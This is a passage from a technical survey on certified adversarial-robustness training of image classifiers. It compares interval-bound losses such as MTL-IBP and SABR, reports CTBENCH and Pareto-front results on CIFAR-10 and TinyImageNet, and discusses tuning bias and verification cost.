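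The same α therefore regularises with different strength in each loss, as the gradients show more directly. In the small network, a gradient step on each loss lowers a weighted mix of the adversarial gap and the interval bound. At α = 0.1, the interval bound's weight in this mix is 10% in CC-IBP, 19% in MTL-IBP and 6% in Exp-IBP. The weight is above α in MTL-IBP because cross-entropy is steeper at larger gaps, with a slope of 0.82 at +1.5 and 0.38 at −0.5. It is below α in Exp-IBP because Exp-IBP divides the gradient of each loss by the loss itself, and the interval loss is larger. Apart from its length, the Exp-IBP gradient for one example has the same form as that of the TAPS product loss, with the TAPS loss replaced by the adversarial loss and a weight w of (1 − α)/α. The TAPS default of w = 5 corresponds to α = 1/6.

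The difference is largest for images that the network already handles well under attack. Suppose the adversarial gap is −10, the interval bound is +5 and α = 0.1. CC-IBP combines these into a gap of −8.5, which gives a loss of 0.0002, so the image has almost no effect on training. MTL-IBP gives a loss of 0.50, so training continues to lower the bound. De Palma and colleagues conclude that MTL-IBP generally leans more towards making networks easy to verify than CC-IBP does.

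### Two earlier hybrids

IBP-R, from *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, also adds an interval term to adversarial training, but the term does not bound the output. It penalises each neuron whose IBP interval runs from a negative l to a positive u by

½ · |l| · u

The penalty is the area of the triangle that a verifier uses to enclose an unstable ReLU, so stable neurons add nothing to it. The attack uses a radius at least 1.6 times the test radius, so that the network is robust by a margin. At a test radius of 2/255, the attack and the penalty both use 4.2/255.

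Unlike COLT, which trains layer by layer, the method needs no stages. It was meant to match COLT's results, and at 2/255 it reached nearly identical accuracies after about 2.6 hours of training, against 8.5 for COLT on the same machine. One variant drops the penalty for images on which the training attack succeeds, since robustness cannot be proved where an attack works. At 8/255 this raised natural accuracy from 51.43% to 52.74% but lowered certified accuracy from 27.87% to 27.55%.

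IBP-R is not expressive, because it does not become IBP training at any penalty weight. Its poor certified accuracy at 8/255 is consistent with the idea that a method must be able to reach the interval loss to certify well. However, the IBP-R network had about 2 million weights and the IBP-trained networks in the comparison had 17 million, so part of the gap may come from size. At 2/255, a wider network trained with IBP-R later reached 80.46% natural and 62.03% certified accuracy, close to the results of the expressive losses.

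AdvIBP, from *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness*, combines the same two losses as MTL-IBP but recomputes their weights at each step. Its designers, Jiameng Fan and Wenchao Li, argued that a fixed weighted sum makes sense only if the two losses do not compete, and that they usually do compete. AdvIBP keeps running averages of the two gradients and compares their directions.

If the gradients of the adversarial and interval losses broadly agree, AdvIBP updates along the line halfway between them. If they conflict, it removes the part of one gradient that would raise the other loss. Suppose the adversarial gradient is (1, 0) and the interval gradient is (−1, 1). If the adversarial loss has priority, the update gradient is (0.5, 0.5), which is at right angles to the interval gradient. A small step against the update gradient lowers the adversarial loss and leaves the interval loss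 unchanged.

AdvIBP decides which loss has priority by measuring how strong the attack was. It takes the gradient at the attacked input and computes how much further the loss could rise within the region if the network were linear. When this number is below a threshold, the attack counts as strong and the adversarial loss has priority. Otherwise the interval loss does. The threshold falls to zero during training, so the later epochs mostly favour the interval loss. AdvIBP computes the weights from past batches because using the current batch would bias the gradient.

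Compared with a version that gave both losses a fixed weight of 1, Fan and Li's AdvIBP reduced the share of test images that IBP could not certify by between 9.1% and 31.9%. De Palma and colleagues disagree that this counts against fixed weights, citing research on multi-task learning in which well-tuned, well-regularised weighted sums match specialised optimisers. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an equal-weight baseline from Fan and Li reached 26.22% certified accuracy with IBP as the verifier, AdvIBP reached 33.43%, and MTL-IBP with α = 0.5 reached about 34.6%.

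These figures show that a fixed weight can do well, but they don't isolate the effect of the weighting, because MTL-IBP also used Shi and colleagues' network initialization and penalties. De Palma and colleagues attribute their lead over the equal-weight baseline partly to those additions and partly to the baseline's stagewise training.

### The original results

De Palma and colleagues trained the seven-layer CNN7 with each loss and certified it with branch and bound, allowing up to 1,800 seconds per image. Their largest dataset was ImageNet64, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Each cell gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent, and the last column repeats SABR's first published results.

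| Dataset and ε | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP | SABR, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 80.09 / 63.78 | 80.11 / 63.24 | 80.61 / 61.65 | 79.24 / 62.84 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.71 / 35.27 | 53.35 / 35.44 | 53.97 / 35.04 | 52.38 / 35.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 38.61 / 26.39 | 37.56 / 26.09 | 38.71 / 26.18 | 28.85 / 20.46 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 19.62 / 11.87 | 20.15 / 12.13 | 22.73 / 13.30 | not tested |

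The gains over SABR were small on CIFAR-10 and smaller still on MNIST. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the differences in certified accuracy are within the noise, since three further runs of CC-IBP had a standard deviation of 0.29 points. SortNet, a specialised architecture, remained ahead at that radius. The best earlier results on ImageNet64 were 16.23% natural accuracy, from CROWN-IBP, and 9.54% certified accuracy, from SortNet.

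Nearly all of the mixtures' gain on TinyImageNet, about nine or ten points of natural accuracy and six of certified accuracy, came from hyperparameter settings. The choice between a small box and a weighted average made little difference. When De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR in the same way, lowering λ from 0.4 to 0.01 and making the L1 penalty on the weights 50 times stronger, it reached 38.68% natural and 25.85% certified accuracy. On ImageNet64, retuned SABR reached 20.33% and 12.39%, matching all the mixtures except Exp-IBP.

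Exp-IBP led on ImageNet64 because of a limit on α. Verification there took so much computation that De Palma and colleagues tried it only on networks trained with α of at least 0.05. This limit suited Exp-IBP better than MTL-IBP because Exp-IBP regularises less at the same α. The other losses might have done better with a smaller α.

The mixtures were also comparatively quick to train because they used a single-step attack, except on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP took about 18 hours to train and STAPS took 85, though on different hardware. The attack cannot be left out, however. At 2/255, replacing the attacked input with the clean one lowered CC-IBP's certified accuracy from 63.78% to 38.80%, even with a larger α to make verification easier. At 8/255, the drop was only from 35.27% to 33.21%.

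In the 2/255 runs, the attack searched a region of radius 4.2/255, as in IBP-R, but the interval bounds covered only 2/255. De Palma and colleagues did this to give the attack more influence, much as SABR had done by shrinking the outputs of unstable ReLUs. An attacked input outside the smaller region can have a higher loss than the interval bound for that region, so the four conditions can fail. The best results at this radius therefore come from a loss that is not strictly expressive, which fits poorly with the theory.

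### Sensitivity to the mixing weight

De Palma and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a range of α values and tested them on the first 1,000 test images. Natural accuracy fell steadily as α rose. The share of images that IBP alone could certify mostly rose, with exceptions for MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP at 8/255. Adversarial accuracy and certified accuracy under branch and bound followed less consistent trends, and in some settings they rose and then fell.

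| ε | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | about 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.01 | about 0.1 |
| 8/255 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The table lists the α values that gave the best trade-offs between natural and certified accuracy. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the best α was smaller for methods whose loss is larger at a given α, so it was smallest for MTL-IBP and largest for Exp-IBP. Exp-IBP was by far the most sensitive to α, with good results only in a narrow range around 0.1.

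Even a weight of 0.01 on the interval bounds can matter, because the bounds are very loose in these networks. If IBP bounds a gap at +100, for example, this weight adds 1 to the mixed gap. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP certified none of the test images for the final CC-IBP network, while the better of CROWN and IBP certified 52.37% and branch and bound certified 63.78%. At 8/255, with α = 0.5, IBP alone certified 34.02% and branch and bound added just over one percentage point.

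The best α therefore depends on the verifier and the radius, as the best λ does for SABR.

### Whether a closer estimate trains a better network

SABR (Müller et al.) and TAPS (Mao et al.) are based on the premise that the main task in certified training is to estimate the worst-case loss precisely while keeping it easy to optimise. The evidence came from very small networks, on which TAPS had the smallest approximation error. On one of them, the methods with smaller errors also had better natural and certified accuracy.

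De Palma and colleagues tested the premise on CNN7, which is too large for an exact solver. They set aside the last 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images for validation and trained on the rest with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR, using five values of α for each loss at each radius. To approximate the worst-case loss, they ran branch and bound for 15 seconds on every score gap of the first 100 validation images, tightening each bound even after proving the gap negative. They inserted the final bounds into the cross-entropy and called the result the branch-and-bound loss. A network's approximation error was its average training loss minus the branch-and-bound loss.

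They defined the best network as the one with the lowest sum of natural loss and branch-and-bound loss. This network often did not have the smallest error. The best networks' training losses were above the reference at 2/255 and below it at 8/255.

To check the selected values of α on more images, they retrained with these values on the full training set and evaluated the networks on the test set. Each cell again gives natural and certified accuracy in per cent.

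| ε | Loss | α of the best network | Accuracy | α with the smallest error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 0.01 | 79.95 / 63.70 | 0.003 | 81.93 / 61.12 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.007 | 79.26 / 63.33 | 0.003 | 79.86 / 62.43 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 0.01 | 79.69 / 63.33 | 0.003 | 81.48 / 60.01 |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 0.5 | 53.62 / 35.11 | 0.7 | 51.45 / 35.29 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.3 | 57.15 / 33.84 | 0.3 | 57.15 / 33.84 |
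| 8/255 | SABR | 0.4 | 57.23 / 33.47 | 0.7 | 51.95 / 35.01 |

In five of the six rows, the network with the smallest error has a lower sum of natural and certified accuracy. It has higher natural and lower certified accuracy at 2/255, and lower natural and higher certified accuracy at 8/255. Calling it worse therefore assumes that a point of natural accuracy counts as much as a point of certified accuracy. For CC-IBP and MTL-IBP at 2/255, the sums differ by 0.6 and 0.3 points, which is about the size of random variation between runs.

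The reference loss also limits the conclusions, because it is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss and can only be too high. At 2/255, this supports De Palma and colleagues' finding that the best networks trained on overestimates, since a training loss above the reference is also above the true worst-case loss. Part of the excess may come from the larger attack radius, which makes the loss cover changes outside the test region. At 8/255, a training loss below the reference could be above or below the true value. The finding that underestimates do better at this radius therefore holds when they are measured against the branch-and-bound loss, but it has not been shown for the true worst-case loss.

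The reference is probably also loosest for the networks with the smallest α, which are the hardest to verify, so its error probably differs across the networks being compared. With only 100 images, a few with very high losses can shift both the average error and the choice of the best network. The test-set accuracies are reliable because they cover 10,000 images, but De Palma and colleagues did not remeasure the approximation errors on that larger set.

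There is also reason to expect a mismatch even with a perfect reference, because the selection rule adds the natural loss to the branch-and-bound loss, whereas the training losses measure only robustness. A network trained on the exact worst-case loss would not minimise that sum. Underestimating the worst-case loss leaves more room for natural accuracy, which may be why it does well at 8/255, where robustness reduces natural accuracy most. At 2/255, training with a loss somewhat above the worst case makes robustness easier to prove, a benefit that the worst-case loss does not measure.

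Varying α changes both the error and the strength of regularisation, so the experiment cannot show the effect of a more precise estimate with regularisation held fixed. Still, it is evidence against choosing settings by their precision. The TAPS experiments are further evidence, since the verifier could rarely certify networks trained on the TAPS loss alone.

The evidence that expressiveness itself matters is less direct. Four losses with different forms gave similar results after similar tuning, so the form seems to matter little within this group. De Palma and colleagues did not give any method outside this group the same tuning at both radii, so their experiments do not establish that a loss must be able to range from the adversarial loss to the interval loss.

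## Accuracy and certified robustness when all methods are tuned alike

Most of the scores so far come from the researchers who proposed each method. They tuned their own method, copied the scores of older ones from earlier publications, and used different verifiers and time limits, so a lead of a point or two may come from the tuning alone. Two studies have since trained the methods on more equal terms. For CTBENCH (ICML 2025), Mao and colleagues tuned eight methods in one codebase and reported one network for each. In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues searched for each method's full range of trade-offs between natural and certified accuracy.

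### What CTBENCH standardised

The main networks in CTBENCH all have the CNN7 architecture, and every method minimises a loss of the same form:

(1 − w) · clean loss + w · robust loss + penalties

The robust loss differs by method, and the weight w lies between 0.7 and 1. All the certified methods start from Shi and colleagues' initial weights and follow the same schedule for a given dataset and radius. Every run uses the same random seed, whereas earlier researchers trained with three seeds and published the best run.

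The codebase also corrects two faults in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, which uses each neuron's mean and spread over the current batch. When earlier code split a large batch into parts to save memory, it computed these statistics separately for each part, which made them less reliable. It also changed the statistics between computing the clean loss and the robust loss, so the two losses in effect belonged to slightly different networks, and researchers could not combine them with a w below 1. Mao and colleagues set the statistics once per batch and use them throughout. With that change, a w below 1 raised both natural and certified accuracy by a large margin at small radii.

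Certification used IBP first, then CROWN-IBP, and then the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB on the remaining images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Replacing MN-BaB with another strong verifier would have changed little. On a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, MN-BaB and the verifier OVAL disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 images. At 8/255 they disagreed on nine.

The effects of the corrected code and of tuning on the improvement are hard to separate, because the corrections made new settings possible. One case suggests that tuning matters more. The published certified accuracy of IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3 was 93.10%. The same settings gave 93.18% in the new code, and tuning raised this to 93.80%. A test on a smaller five-layer network suggests that the code matters more. With identical settings, IBP's certified accuracy was 92.88% in the new code and 81.81% in De Palma and colleagues' code.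 However, Mao and colleagues had chosen those settings using their own code, so the comparison favours it.

### The CTBENCH scores

Each cell below gives natural, adversarial and certified accuracy (%), in that order. With ordinary training, the same architecture has a natural accuracy of 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
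|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67 / 72.41 / about 0 | 78.71 / 35.93 / about 0 | 46.78 / 33.16 / about 0 |
| EDAC | 89.18 / 72.42 / about 0 | 78.95 / 42.48 / about 0 | 46.79 / 33.16 / about 0 |
| IBP | 67.49 / 56.10 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.48 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.84 / 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.28 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.77 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.31 / 22.14 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 65.56 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 36.11 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 21.16 / 20.96 |
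| TAPS | 74.44 / 62.62 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.69 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.71 / 21.58 |
| STAPS | 77.05 / 66.09 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.54 / 35.11 | 30.63 / 22.57 / 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 67.69 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 36.02 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 28.49 / 27.73 |

As before, "about 0" means that the verifier proved none of ten test images robust within 1,000 seconds each. The network may still be hard to fool, and its certified accuracy may be above 0. If the verifier could certify a quarter of all images, it would still fail on all of ten randomly chosen images about one time in 18.

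Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, reported the opposite ranking on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 0.006, or about 1.5/255, they certified 67% of images for a PGD network and 1% for an IBP network. They had trained the PGD network at 8/255 but the IBP network at only 2/255, and their architecture had about 191,000 weights, compared with more than 10 million in CNN7. At a radius of 0.001, they certified 94% of images for the PGD network. An ordinarily trained CNN7 classifies only 91% correctly, so they probably counted every image whose predicted class could not change, even if the prediction was wrong. Their result is weak evidence about which training method is better.

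In the CTBENCH results, certified training lowers natural accuracy by 10 to 21 points compared with PGD at 2/255, and by 24 to 30 points at 8/255. But a verifier can prove that the certifiably trained networks are robust on nearly all the inputs where attacks fail. For MTL-IBP, certified accuracy is 3.3 points below adversarial accuracy at 2/255 and 0.6 points below it at 8/255.

Equal tuning also reduced the advantage of newer methods over IBP. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP's certified error was 8.15% higher than that of the best newer method in published results and 2.48% higher after tuning. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the lead of the best newer method in certified accuracy fell from 0.47 points to 0.13. At the small radii, the best newer method still led by 8.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.9 on TinyImageNet.

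### Variation across random seeds

Mao and colleagues repeated the certified methods with three seeds to measure random variation. The table gives the mean certified accuracy and its standard deviation.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 (%) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 (%) | TinyImageNet, 1/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 55.32 ± 0.68 | 34.99 ± 0.28 | 19.87 ± 0.19 |
| CROWN-IBP | 56.69 ± 0.58 | 32.49 ± 0.18 | 21.69 ± 0.42 |
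| SABR | 63.62 ± 0.22 | 34.97 ± 0.62 | 21.14 ± 0.20 |
| TAPS | 61.37 ± 0.09 | 34.89 ± 0.40 | 21.54 ± 0.22 |
| STAPS | 63.96 ± 0.27 | 35.32 ± 0.25 | 22.03 ± 0.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 64.00 ± 0.37 | 35.23 ± 0.18 | 27.49 ± 0.21 |

At 8/255, every method except CROWN-IBP has a certified accuracy between 34.89% and 35.32%, which is too close to rank them. Their natural accuracies differ more, with a mean of 53.72% for MTL-IBP and 48.74% for IBP. At 2/255, SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP are practically tied in certified accuracy. One method has a clear lead only on TinyImageNet.

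Le and Cao (2026) report much larger seed variation in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. Natural accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.06 points, while certified accuracy at ε = 0.007 had a mean of 54.3% and a standard deviation of 28.9 points. They compared this variation with the gains reported in eleven papers, including the SABR paper, and concluded that such gains are probably unconvincing.

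However, Le and Cao used ordinary training, which does not optimize for robustness or provability. Their radius is also in the narrow range where mean certified accuracy drops from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a slight difference between networks changes whether many images are certified. They tested only 100 images per network. For certified training, the relevant deviations are the 0.1 to 0.7 points in CTBENCH, although three seeds give only a rough estimate.

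### Why one score per method can mislead

On CTBENCH, MTL-IBP has the highest natural and certified accuracy of the certified methods in all three settings. That ranking depends on which network represents each method. Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy and treated natural accuracy as a bonus. According to Kaulen and colleagues, De Palma and colleagues tuned for the sum of the two, and most other researchers did not disclose their objective. A method can look weak because researchers tuned it for a different balance between natural and certified accuracy.

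Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare whole Pareto fronts, which contain only networks that no other network dominates. One network dominates another if it is at least as good in both natural and certified accuracy and better in at least one. A network with 80% natural and 64% certified accuracy dominates one with 78% and 63%. A network with 82% and 62% has higher natural but lower certified accuracy than the first, so choosing between them requires deciding how much each kind of accuracy matters.

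Their search for the front of each method has these steps.

1. Train networks with 10 random combinations of settings and measure their natural accuracy. Estimate certified accuracy with fast verifiers only (IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN).
2. Fit a statistical model to each of the two accuracies. The model predicts the result of untried settings and how uncertain the prediction is.
3. Choose the settings expected to push the front outward the most, measured by the area under it.
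4. Train a network with these settings, add the result to the data, and return to step 2 until the run has tried 100 combinations.
5. Repeat the search with three seeds, which makes 300 trials per method and benchmark, and merge the fronts.
6. Certify the networks on the merged front with α,β-CROWN, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. If there are more than five, group the nearly identical ones and certify one from each group.

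The search covers general settings, such as the learning rate and schedule length, and each method's own parameters. It excludes very unbalanced networks, such as those with less than 60% natural accuracy or less than 40% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. To check that any gains did not come from their own code, Kaulen and colleagues also retrained networks with the published settings and got scores similar to the original ones.

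The fast verifiers in step 1 do not always rank networks in the same order as the full verifier. For networks on the front, the rank correlation was between 0.84 and 1 at 8/255, but at 2/255 it was 0.67 for SABR and only 0.33 for MTL-IBP. Both methods rely heavily on branch and bound at that radius. In the CTBENCH experiments, CROWN-IBP certified 23.31% of images for the MTL-IBP network, while MN-BaB certified 64.41%. The search may therefore have discarded some settings that would have done best under full verification.

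### The Pareto fronts

For each front, the table gives the network with the highest natural accuracy, one from the middle, and the one with the highest certified accuracy. Each cell gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Setting | Training | Highest natural | Middle | Highest certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 | 71.40 / 55.54 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
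| | CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 | 77.69 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 79.90 / 64.49 |
| | MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 79.10 / 64.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 62.20 / 28.33 | 56.87 / 32.83 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 61.43 / 28.72 | 55.11 / 33.77 | 49.73 / 34.78 |
| | SABR | 59.12 / 28.68 | 58.12 / 31.55 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| | MTL-IBP | 58.82 / 32.55 | 55.03 / 34.72 | 51.87 / 35.74 |
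| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.24 / 20.79 | 32.12 / 21.60 | 31.92 / 21.82 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 32.38 / 20.71 | 31.21 / 20.96 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 42.27 / 23.13 | 42.10 / 27.42 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.80 / 30.45 | none | 39.75 / 30.67 |

At the small radii, the joint Pareto front of all methods contains only SABR and MTL-IBP networks. SABR is ahead at high natural accuracy. On CIFAR-10, its middle network dominates the MTL-IBP network with the highest natural accuracy. MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy in both settings. It leads SABR by 1.8 points on TinyImageNet but by only 0.12 points on CIFAR-10, which is well below the variation between seeds.

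At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the joint front, and the differences are modest. IBP and CROWN-IBP do best when natural accuracy has priority, and SABR and MTL-IBP do best when certified accuracy does. MTL-IBP's five-point lead over IBP in natural accuracy in CTBENCH therefore came largely from comparing only one point on each method's trade-off curve. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, tuned IBP reached 94.00% certified accuracy, slightly more than any of the newer methods. Kaulen and colleagues suspect that methods based on interval bounds have reached their limit on that benchmark.

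CTBENCH tuned all methods, but not equally well, and the largest corrections to its results concern CROWN-IBP and TinyImageNet. At 2/255, the new CROWN-IBP network with the highest certified accuracy beat its CTBENCH counterpart by 8.7 points in natural accuracy and 3.8 in certified accuracy. Part of this gain may come from a difference in the method rather than better tuning, because Kaulen and colleagues bounded each score gap separately, while Mao and colleagues used a faster version in CTBENCH that bounds the loss directly. On TinyImageNet, SABR's natural accuracy rose from 30.58% to 40.61% and its certified accuracy from 20.96% to 28.86%. The new SABR networks use a region ratio λ of 0.001 or 0.002, compared with 0.4 in CTBENCH.

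The newer search also has limits. It capped λ at 0.5, although both the original SABR experiments and CTBENCH used 0.7 at 8/255. The SABR network with the highest certified accuracy at that radius has λ = 0.5, so a wider range might have extended the front. Kaulen and colleagues also trained with batches of 512 images to use their hardware fully, even though their preliminary experiments had shown that larger batches hurt certified training.

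### Which settings matter most

Kaulen and colleagues estimated each setting's importance by how much of the variation in predicted accuracy it accounted for. For IBP and CROWN-IBP, one of the most important settings was the weight on the clean loss, which recent researchers had mostly dropped. Judging by the search settings, the IBP network with 75.26% natural accuracy at 2/255 ended training with a clean-loss weight of about 0.89, while the one with 69.18% ended with about 0.18.

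For CROWN-IBP, the weight on the tighter bound at the end of training mattered most on CIFAR-10. The best networks were trained with a high final weight at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and a weight near zero at 8/255. The search produced the same rule as Zhang and colleagues, although it started without prior knowledge of good settings.

The region ratio λ in SABR and the mixing weight α in MTL-IBP were highly important in every setting. At small radii, their best values were lower than those used before. At 2/255, the SABR networks had λ between 0.012 and 0.029, compared with 0.1 in CTBENCH, and the MTL-IBP networks had α between 0.001 and 0.002, compared with 0.01. Training on regions wider than the test region, with attacks that searched even further, compensated for the lower values. One SABR network was trained at 1.5 times the test radius.

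Because of this interaction, varying α or λ alone does not always show a method's full range. Kaulen and colleagues tried 20 values of α for MTL-IBP, keeping De Palma and colleagues' other settings fixed. The full search could do better than this at 2/255 and about equally well at 8/255.

### Tuning on the test images

Mao and colleagues tuned on the test images, as is common in the field, and Kaulen and colleagues did the same for the fronts above to keep their results comparable. This inflates the scores because the best of many noisy results is partly lucky. If ten settings are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best score will be about 0.46 points too high on average, which is more than many of the differences in this section.

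To see how much this matters, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 search, choosing the settings on a held-out fifth of the training images and evaluating the resulting networks on the test images. The new fronts were worse than the original ones for every method at 2/255, and almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods do on new images. If the networks also had a fifth fewer images to train on, that may explain some of the drop.

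The inflation probably affects the ranking of methods less than their absolute scores, because every method benefited from it. But it favours methods with more settings to tune, which have more chances of a lucky result.

When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the 2/255 networks with three seeds, some networks on the original front were worse than others on it. They treat a difference as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they saw.

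### Hours of proof

The search is demanding, but at 2/255 most of the computation went into verification. The table compares the time to train and test 300 networks in the search with the time to certify one finished network on all 10,000 test images. Each experiment used one Nvidia H100 graphics processor. The times for a single network are calculated from the average time per image.

| Training | Search, 2/255 (h) | One network, 2/255 (h) | Search, 8/255 (h) | One network, 8/255 (h) | Search, TinyImageNet (h) | One network, TinyImageNet (h) |
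|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 96 | 21 | 159 | 38 | 758 | 45 |
| CROWN-IBP | 318 | 75 | 457 | 25 | 1,568 | 42 |
| SABR | 227 | 145 | 297 | 43 | 1,495 | 127 |
| MTL-IBP | 237 | 132 | 340 | 33 | 1,577 | 104 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a trial in the MTL-IBP search took about 47 minutes, and certifying one network took five and a half days. Certifying the whole MTL-IBP front took 1,315 hours, and certifying the SABR front took 1,590 hours. Certification takes longest at 2/255 because branch and bound adds the most there to what fast verifiers can certify.

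Much of this time goes to images that the verifier never resolves. Reducing the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut the total from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 for SABR. Kaulen and colleagues describe the saving as more than tenfold, but these figures show a six- to sevenfold saving. The certified accuracies fell, but mostly the same networks remained on the front. Kaulen and colleagues recommend short limits for comparing settings and long ones only for final scores. They would also like researchers to develop networks that are quick to verify, instead of gaining accuracy through ever longer proofs.

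### The networks in the 2026 competition

The newest scores are for the MTL-IBP networks that Kaulen trained and proposed as a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition. Ladner and colleagues report the networks' accuracy and the share of test images on which α,β-CROWN timed out after 1,000 seconds.

| Setting | Network | Natural (%) | Certified (%) | Undecided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
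| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

The first CNN7 has higher natural and certified accuracy than every CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 in the table of fronts. At 8/255, the standard network has about the same certified accuracy as the best CTBENCH networks and almost three points more natural accuracy than the best of them. These comparisons are not equal, because the competition has no SABR or IBP networks trained under the same conditions.

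At 2/255, the undecided images now matter more than the differences between training methods. The verifier left 6.58% of images undecided for the standard network, over 50 times the 0.12-point gap between SABR and MTL-IBP in the Pareto study. Ladner and colleagues call verification a major bottleneck for further progress. Their benchmark has ten images for each of six networks, chosen by difficulty. α,β-CROWN found no answer within 1,000 seconds for three of every ten, so the benchmark can measure whether verifiers improve.

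### Methods outside the comparisons

Both studies cover only training with interval bounds, apart from the adversarial methods in CTBENCH. Randomised smoothing instead classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Its guarantee applies to this combined classifier and holds with high probability. Mao and colleagues compared their networks with published scores for a recent version of randomised smoothing. The best smoothed classifier certified 51.98% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255, far fewer than the interval-based methods did.

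SortNet, the specialised architecture that led at 8/255 in the original SABR and MTL-IBP comparisons, is a stronger competitor. Neither study retrained it, so its published certified accuracy of 40.39% reflects its own training and tuning. Even so, this is 4.9 points higher than the newest MTL-IBP network at this radius, a much larger difference than random seeds or tuning on the test images would explain.

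Limiting how far the scores can move also makes certification simple. If no allowed change can move any score by more than ε, an input is certified when the right class leads every other class by more than 2ε. Checking this takes one ordinary pass through the network, without any branch and bound. SortNet's result means that the plateau near 35% at 8/255 comes from the interval-based methods and the architecture they share, and is not a limit of the task.

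## Using each kind of training to improve the other

The last section ranked certified methods mainly by what a verifier could prove. Certified training might also help the many users who need a network that is hard to attack but don't need a proof. Adversarial training can help certified training too, because an adversarially trained network is more accurate than a certified one and can act as its teacher during training.

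### Attacks on certified networks

In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023), De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues compared adversarial training with four certified methods: plain IBP, IBP with Shi and colleagues' recipe, CROWN-IBP and CAP. They trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet and tested them with AutoAttack, a suite of strong attacks that has become the standard test of adversarial accuracy. They limited either the change to each pixel, as in the experiments described so far, or the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). The table gives adversarial accuracy in per cent.

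| Dataset | Limit on the change | Adversarial training | IBP, Shi recipe | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 per pixel | 97.9 | 98.3 | 97.4 |
| MNIST | 0.3 per pixel | 90.5 | 94.2 | 77.6 |
| MNIST | 0.4 per pixel | 67.9 | 89.6 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per pixel | 62.2 | 52.4 | 57.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 30.2 | 32.5 | 22.5 |
| MNIST | length 0.75 | 96.5 | 87.6 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | length 36/255 | 70.2 | 15.1 | 55.3 |

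Under the per-pixel limit, IBP networks resisted attacks better than adversarially trained ones on MNIST and, by about two points, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Adversarially trained networks resisted attacks better in the other settings, by up to 20 points on TinyImageNet. They also had higher natural accuracy in every setting, by up to 25 points on CIFAR-10 and 35 on TinyImageNet. Under the Euclidean limit, the paradox of certified training disappeared, and CAP, the tightest of the four relaxations, did much better than IBP.

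On CIFAR-10, adversarial training ran for 150 epochs, CAP for 60, Shi and colleagues' recipe for 160 and CROWN-IBP for 2,000, each with its own optimiser settings. Differences of two or three points may therefore have little to do with the loss functions. The study also left out methods that mix attacks with bounds, such as SABR and TAPS.

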